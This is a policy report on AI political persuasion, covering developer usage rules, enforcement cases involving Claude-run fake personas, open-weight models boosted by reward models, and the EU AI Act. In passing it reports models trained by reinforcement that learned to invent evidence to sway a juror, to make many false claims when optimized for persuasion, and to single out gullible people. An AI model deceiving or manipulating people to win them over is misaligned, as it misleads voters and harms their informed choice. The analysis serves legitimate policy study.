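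None of Anthropic's reported tests measures how optimizing for persuasion affects compliance with its rules. A tester could use a reward model to choose the most persuasive of Claude's drafts on a political issue, then count how many of the chosen replies broke the rule on false information. Even if Claude generally behaves well, this selection could favor its least careful drafts.

### Whether customers follow them

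Some customers have ignored the rules. Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Chatbot Used for Automated Political Messaging* describes a 2025 operation that used Claude to run more than 100 political personas on Facebook and X. The operators used it both to write for these fake accounts and to decide when they should comment on, like or share other people's posts. The personas reached tens of thousands of real accounts, though none of their posts went viral.

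Anthropic reported another case in September 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers* describes about 70 websites that posed as independent local news outlets but were all connected to an advertising agency in France. With Claude's help, the network published at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages. Most of the articles attracted few readers. Anthropic banned the organization, as it had banned the accounts behind the personas.

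These cases show that a developer can find large deceptive operations, but it may not find them until they have published thousands of messages. We can't estimate from them what share of operations Anthropic catches, because the ones it misses don't appear in its reports. The low engagement may not be typical either, since more skillful operations might be harder to detect.

OpenAI and Anthropic have different rules for campaigns that use AI openly. Vector Political's texting service for Democrats, for example, has no apparent need for fake accounts. If such a service ran on an OpenAI model, it would break the ban on chatbots that interact with voters, even if it was honest. On Claude, it could now comply with Anthropic's rules by disclosing that it was an AI and who paid for it, and by keeping its claims accurate.

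OpenAI doesn't necessarily review such a service in advance. It will require approval for businesses that give others direct access to its models, but not for an application merely because a model powers its features, and a texting company could fall into the second group. OpenAI would then have to notice a violation in the company's traffic or hear about it from a voter, a journalist or a rival campaign. Rivals have a good reason to complain, which may make enforcement easier in politics than elsewhere, but they first have to find out which model the campaign uses.

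### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion as a severe risk

Until April 2025, OpenAI also limited how persuasive its models could be. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks, listed persuasion as one of four categories to test before release, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and a model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI rated each model from low to critical and could release only those rated medium or lower after safeguards. In 2024 it rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion.

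This rule came closer than any usage policy to limiting persuasive ability itself, because it applied regardless of how customers intended to use the model. It could also have covered accidental increases, like the 3.5-point difference between two versions of GPT-4o in the 2025 experiments.

OpenAI removed the persuasion category when it revised the framework. Under the new version, it tracks only risks of severe harm, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through the Model Spec, the ban on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

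Critics thought this left too much out. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that the change was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on technology and media, argued in the same article that it ignored people at particular risk, such as children and those living under authoritarian governments.

There is a fair case for OpenAI's decision. One persuasive conversation doesn't kill anyone, and most of its effect on political opinions seems to fade within months. Society also has more time to respond to persuasion than to a released pathogen. If the framework is only for catastrophes, ordinary campaign persuasion probably doesn't belong in it.

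The weak point is the assumption that harm can be repaired if it fades. A week-long shift in opinion can still decide an election held that week, and the winner stays in office for years. The replacement usage policy bars customers from running campaign chatbots, but it doesn't require OpenAI to measure how persuasive a model is before releasing it. Without measuring this, the company may not learn that an update has made its model much more persuasive until outsiders test it.

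OpenAI could resume measuring persuasion without treating it as a catastrophic risk. It could repeat the 2025 experiments on a smaller scale with each new model and report the model's persuasive effect and accuracy alongside those of the previous version. A large rise in persuasive effect or a large fall in accuracy could trigger further testing before release.

### Campaigns that need no developer's permission

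All of these rules depend on the developer controlling access. A campaign that downloads an open-weight model can run it on its own computers, where no company can see the prompts or cut off access. Meta's license for Llama 3.1 prohibits disinformation and impersonation but not campaigning, and Meta can't monitor private copies of the model.

The campaign would not have to accept a weak model either, because a reward model made the small Llama-3.1-8B about as persuasive as a leading model from August 2024. The main obstacle is collecting enough conversations to train the reward model. A national party could pay for a reward model and share it with all its candidates. If anyone published a good one, every campaign could use it.

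A rough calculation gives an idea of what a large developer's refusal would still achieve. The improved Llama moved opinion by about 9 percentage points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved it by 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, so about 12.5 points. A campaign that had to use Llama instead would lose

$$\frac{3.5}{12.5} = 28\%$$

of its effect per conversation. That is a real reduction, but the campaign would keep most of the effect. The figure is also specific to those models. The newest commercial models may have a bigger lead, and open-weight models have improved as well.

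Even this reduction requires all the leading developers to refuse. If OpenAI turns a campaign away but Anthropic accepts it, the campaign can use Claude instead. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* found Claude models the most persuasive of those it compared, so the campaign might even gain from switching.

A refusal can also make voters worse off if campaigns turn to less accurate models instead. A developer that served campaigns under strict conditions could require them to use one of its more accurate models, keep records of that use and let an auditor inspect the records. A campaign running its own copy of Llama would face none of these conditions. This is the best practical argument for conditional access over refusal, but it works only if the developer enforces the conditions.

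Abstention achieves much more in the developers' own products. People already bring their questions to general-purpose chatbots, whereas a campaign using an open-weight model has to find its own audience. If OpenAI or Anthropic trained its main chatbot to favor a candidate, it could reach an audience that no campaign could assemble, and many of those people would not expect the chatbot to try to persuade them. A developer that refuses to do this removes that danger from its own service, even if others use Llama for persuasion.

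## What European Union law forbids

A company's usage policy binds only its customers, but a law can also bind a campaign that runs an open-weight model on its own computers. The European Union's AI Act prohibits some kinds of manipulation, but it doesn't prohibit using a language model for political persuasion or training one to persuade. A chatbot that persuades voters with many false claims might still be illegal, depending on whether a changed vote can count as a "significant harm", which no court appears to have decided.

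Other EU rules are more likely to affect campaigns. They require disclosure, limit the use of personal data, and, from December 2027, will treat chatbots built to influence votes as high-risk products.

### The ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since February 2, 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divides it into four conditions, and a practice is illegal only if it meets all of them:

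1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behavior. They do this by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, which leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
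4. The distorted behavior causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

These guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German federal regulator Bundesnetzagentur, adds that each case needs its own assessment.

Most campaigns would easily meet the first condition. It covers a party that builds a chatbot for its own use, and a foreign company whose system's output is used in the EU. Releasing a system under an open-source license does not exempt it. A private citizen who uses a chatbot for purely personal purposes has no duties as a user, but the company that supplied the chatbot still has duties.

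### Techniques that a model learns by itself

The Commission originally proposed to ban only subliminal techniques, such as images that flash by too quickly to notice. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques. Without these amendments, the ban would hardly have affected chatbots that only write text.

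The Act doesn't define manipulative or deceptive techniques. In the European Commission's view, manipulative techniques aim to influence behavior in a way that undermines a person's free choice, typically by exploiting biases or psychological weaknesses. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. This legal sense of deception is broader than the ordinary one, because the speaker need not have reason to know that a claim is false.

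The Commission holds that a system can be "purposefully" manipulative without anyone intending the manipulation. It considers a system covered even if the system learned manipulative techniques from its training data or because they earned a reward in training, or learned deceptive techniques by reinforcement because they improved its performance. The courtroom models that Wei and colleagues trained closely fit this last description, since they learned to invent evidence that swayed the juror.

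The ban doesn't cover incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions. An ordinary hallucination, in which a model makes a false statement that its developers didn't intend, usually isn't a deceptive technique either. For this second exception, the provider should have warned users and added safeguards, and nobody should have intended or deployed the system for a sensitive context. The Commission gives elections as an example of such a context.

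### Distortion and lawful persuasion

The Commission borrows its test for distortion from consumer law. A regulator has to prove only that the system was capable of changing someone's decision, not that it did. The regulator asks how an average member of the targeted group would react, but can also consider particular individuals if the manipulation is highly personalized.

True statements can fail this test too. The Court of Justice has held in consumer cases that accurate information can mislead people if its presentation is distorting. In principle, this reasoning could cover a chatbot that makes only true claims about free buses but hides the cost. But one-sided argument is normal in politics, so a regulator would probably need to show more than an omission.

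Lawful persuasion falls outside the ban. The Commission describes it as open about its aims, based on relevant and accurate information, and respectful of people's freedom to decide. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason. Consent and compliance with other laws, such as data protection law, also make persuasion more likely to fall outside the ban. The Commission adds that persuasion aligns the interests of both parties, a description that fits a shop and its customer better than a political party and a voter.

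### The separate rule on vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. As in the general ban, the exploitation must have the objective or effect of materially distorting behavior, and must cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A regulator doesn't have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision, because people with these vulnerabilities may already find it harder to protect themselves.

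The European Commission gives the example of a chatbot that identifies migrants' discontent and pushes them toward extremism, including violence. Extreme poverty and unemployment can also count as vulnerabilities, but loneliness can't, since anyone may experience it.

Undecided voters aren't a vulnerable group in this sense. Nor are gullible people, although Williams and colleagues found that a trained model could learn to single them out. The rule would be relevant if a campaign's model learned to exploit older voters' reduced cognitive capacity by frightening them with false stories about their pensions. To be forbidden, exploiting gullibility in general would have to fall under Article 5(1)(a).

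### A party's chatbot before an election

Suppose a party in an EU country retrains an open-weight model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for measured changes in voters' opinions. Before a national election, the party deploys it as a chatbot to persuade undecided voters to support its candidates. The chatbot tells them it is an AI run by the party. About 30% of its claims are inaccurate, as in the most persuasive conversations of the 2025 experiments, and the party knows this from its own tests.

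| Condition | Argument for a violation | Argument against | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market, service or use | The party built the chatbot and runs it | None | Met |
| Deceptive technique | The reward ignored truth, and the party knew the error rate | The errors may be ordinary mistakes | Probably met |
| Material distortion | Voters rely on false claims that they rarely notice | Voters know who is speaking and can check | Uncertain |
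| Significant harm | False claims could affect who governs | No voter suffers an injury or a financial loss | Probably not met |

The party's best defense against the charge that its model used a deceptive technique is that language models make mistakes. The party can't rely on the Commission's exception for hallucinations, because it deployed the model in an election, but that doesn't prove the charge. An investigator could compare the model's error rate before and after training. If the rate rose from 16% to 30%, the training probably taught the model to make false claims. If the rate was already 30% before training, the errors look more like a limitation of the model, though the party still chose to use it.

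Distortion is harder to show because the ban requires a plausible link between the deceptive technique and the changed behavior. By the rough estimate from the 2025 experiments, removing the false claims from the most persuasive conversations would reduce a shift of 15.9 percentage points by only about 2. The party could therefore argue that true claims and other features of the conversation produced most of the effect:

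$$\frac{15.9 - 2}{15.9} \approx 87\%$$

The regulator could answer that even the remaining 2 points might change some votes, and that a plausible link is enough. It would also have to connect the shift in opinion to a decision. The Commission's account of impairment covers the forming of opinions and beliefs, but the article itself refers to a decision the person would not otherwise have made. A voter who moves from 40 to 49 on a 100-point scale may still vote as she had planned.

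### Whether a changed vote is a significant harm

On a narrow reading, European Union law does not forbid optimizing language models for political persuasion. The main harms the European Commission lists are physical, psychological, financial and economic. Broader harm to society can add to these in some cases, but the effects on individuals must still be material and significant. The Commission also wants regulators to interpret the prohibitions narrowly, because it regards violations as the most serious interference with other people's freedoms and they carry the highest fines. EU law also protects freedom of expression, though the details differ from the constitutional limits in the United States.

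The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also support the narrow reading. The Commission describes lawful political influencing as a legitimate activity. It also treats a party's persuasive chatbot as a high-risk system, which the Act regulates but doesn't prohibit.

On the broad reading, deceiving many voters can be a significant harm even if none of them is hurt in any other way. One aim of the Act is to protect democracy. The Commission wants regulators to judge whether a harm is significant by considering how many people it affects, whether it can be reversed, and whether it indirectly affects society. A voter can't take back her vote after the election, even if the chatbot's effect on her opinion soon fades. The high-risk classification doesn't protect the party, because a high-risk system is still illegal if it meets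 all the conditions of Article 5.

The narrow reading seems more likely to prevail. If the harm were that the wrong party gained a vote, a regulator would have to decide which party was the wrong one. Supporters of the broad reading can avoid this by saying the harm is the loss of a free and informed choice. But the third condition already requires that loss, so the fourth would then add almost nothing.

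The case would be much stronger if the false claims did people more concrete harm. A chatbot that told a rival's supporters the wrong election date could keep them from voting. If it claimed that an ethnic minority was stealing ballots and encouraged attacks on its members, the risk of physical harm would clearly be relevant.

### Fines and enforcement

A violation of Article 5 can bring a fine of up to €35 million. For a business with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, the maximum is 7% of that turnover. The party in the example would probably face the €35 million maximum, unless a regulator treated it as a business.

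National market surveillance authorities enforce the ban. They can investigate on their own initiative, and anyone who suspects a violation can complain to them. A rival party or a voter could therefore start a case, but would need examples of what the chatbot told people in private. If a case affects several countries, a shared procedure can end in a decision by the Commission.

As of early October 2026, there appears to have been no public fine or court ruling against a political chatbot under Article 5. That is weak evidence about whether such chatbots are legal, because the authorities are new and cannot easily see the conversations.

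### High-risk rules for chatbots that seek votes

Point 8(b) of Annex III to the AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote. The European Commission's draft applies this to a chatbot that political actors use to persuade voters to support a candidate or policy. The classification depends on the provider's intention, including how it advertises the system, so nobody has to show that the chatbot changed any votes.

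This definition fits persuasion optimization much better than the ban does. It covers chatbots built for parties, campaign groups and outside organizations. Developers would also find it hard to avoid by splitting the software into parts, because the Commission treats AI systems that work together toward a high-risk purpose as one system. A language model that writes drafts and a reward model that picks the most persuasive draft would probably count as one.

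Tools whose output voters don't see directly are excluded. The Commission's draft gives these examples:

| System | High-risk under point 8(b)? |
|---|---|
| Chatbot that argues for a party with voters | Yes |
| System that targets political advertisements | Yes |
| AI that recommends a party based on a voter's views | Yes |
| Tool that drafts slogans for party staff to review and deliver | No |
| Tool that schedules rallies or manages volunteers | No |
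| Neutral chatbot about voting times and places | No |

The exception for drafting leaves a gap. A party could use a model trained to change opinions to write its leaflets and have staff approve them, and the model would not be classed as high-risk, even though a chatbot trained with the same reward would be.

The law is less clear about policy debates between elections. The Commission says a system must be meant for use in the context of an election or referendum to be covered, yet its own example includes a chatbot that argues for a policy. A chatbot that promotes rent control a week before a vote on it is clearly covered, but one that does so two years before the next election might not be.

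General-purpose chatbots are another uncertain case. Under the draft, they can stay outside the high-risk class if they have sufficient safeguards, such as refusing to give voting advice or offering only neutral information about elections. In *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), the European Partnership for Democracy reads this to mean that a chatbot without such safeguards could count as high-risk. The group welcomes the draft but asks the Commission to specify which safeguards are enough. It expects the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

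Providers of high-risk systems have to assess and reduce risks, manage their data properly and make human oversight possible. These duties would give an auditor much more to examine than Article 5 does, but they don't apply yet. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, amendments known as the Digital Omnibus set the start date for Annex III systems at December 2, 2027. Until then, campaigns can use persuasive chatbots without meeting these requirements.

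### Manipulation risk in the most advanced models

The AI Act also has rules for developers of general-purpose models, which a campaign might use to build a chatbot. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can meet the safety duties. According to the European Commission, the Code is voluntary and its safety chapter concerns only a few providers of the most advanced models.

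These developers must always assess four risks, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University: "harmful manipulation," weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. They estimate how likely and how severe each risk is, decide whether it is acceptable, and add safeguards until it is. ALLAI (2025) notes that they also have to write scenarios of how the risk could arise in the real world.

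OpenAI removed persuasion from its own list of severe risks in 2025. But it has signed the Code, which brings back part of the testing for persuasion by requiring signatories to consider whether their models could manipulate people on a large scale. The Code doesn't limit how persuasive a model may be, and the developer makes the first judgment about what is acceptable.

The party in the example would probably have no such duties if it retrained a small model like Llama-3.1-8B, which is far from the most advanced. But a reward model made that model about as persuasive as a leading commercial one from 2024. A rule based on general capability can therefore miss a model that is dangerous in only one respect.

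### Telling voters that they are talking to an AI

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. This rule has applied since August 2026 and covers the party's chatbot whether or not what the chatbot says is true. It doesn't require the party to tell voters that it trained the chatbot to change their opinions.

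The European Commission thinks such labels reduce the risk of deception but don't always remove it. A chatbot that discloses that it is a chatbot can still violate Article 5 if it meets all four conditions. In the party's case, the disclosure helps show that the influence is open, but it doesn't correct the false claims.

### Is a conversation an advertisement?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024) may matter sooner than the high-risk rules. It has applied in full since October 10, 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes guidelines before new regulation comes into force* reports that political advertisements must carry a clear label and a notice with information such as the sponsor's identity and contact details.

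The Regulation's definition of political advertising covers messages that a political party sends by any means, including through its own staff. A text message that invites voters to chat with the party's model would almost certainly qualify. The model's replies probably would too, since the party pays for the system and uses it to win votes.

It is reasonable to argue that the EU's rules on political advertising don't cover a party's chatbot. An advertisement is normally a finished message that someone can label, store and show to a regulator, whereas a chatbot writes each reply in answer to a particular person. Asking the chatbot on a party's website about its bus policy is similar to phoning the party's office. The party could put the label and notice at the start of the conversation, but it is less clear what it would have to keep as the advertisement.

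If the conversation does count as political advertising, the limits on targeting could be strict. According to the European Commission's summary, online political advertisers may target people only with personal data collected from them, and only with their explicit consent. They may not build profiles from sensitive data, which in EU law includes data on political opinions and health. They also may not target anyone at least a year below voting age.

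A persuasive chatbot often learns a voter's political opinions by asking about them. Suppose a woman says that she votes for the Greens but worries about crime, and the chatbot changes its argument to suit her. On a strict reading of the law, it has used sensitive data to tailor an advertisement. On a milder reading, targeting means choosing who receives an advertisement, so replying to what she has just said does not count. The strict reading would make it hard to run any responsive political chatbot, so regulators may prefer to focus on profiles that a campaign stores and uses again.

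Tailoring the text made it only slightly more persuasive in the 2025 experiments, so the Regulation protects voters' data better than it limits the chatbot's influence on their opinions.

### Training, use and inaccuracy

EU law mostly regulates what happens after training. The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a system reaches the market or enters service, and it separately exempts systems built only for scientific research. The European Commission accepts that developers may experiment with manipulative techniques before release. A political party could therefore train a model on simulated voters without violating Article 5, even if the model learned to lie.

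The exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. If the party keeps training the model on live conversations with voters, it is using the system, and Article 5 applies. Data protection law also covers any personal data in those conversations, whether the party uses that data for training or targeting.

| Rule | Applies from | Does it cover training? | Does it cover false claims? |
|---|---|---|---|
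| Article 5 ban | February 2025 | Not before the system reaches the market or enters service | Only as part of harmful manipulation or exploitation |
| Duties for the most advanced models | August 2025 | Yes, through risk assessment | Only as part of manipulation risk |
| Political advertising regulation | October 2025 | No | No |
| Disclosure under Article 50 | August 2026 | No, but it affects the chatbot's design | No |
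| High-risk duties | December 2027 | Partly, through risk and data management | Possibly, through an accuracy requirement |

The high-risk duties come closest to addressing inaccuracy directly. The European Commission writes that they should ensure that systems "perform accurately and as intended". A system that reads medical scans does both when it gives a correct diagnosis. For a persuasive chatbot, the two can conflict, because the party intends it to win votes and it may do that partly with false claims. Regulators could interpret accuracy as the share of the chatbot's factual claims that are true, and require the party to measure and report it. But if they interpret accuracy only as how well the chatbot achieves its purpose, a chatbot 30% of whose factual claims are false could pass because it is good at changing votes.
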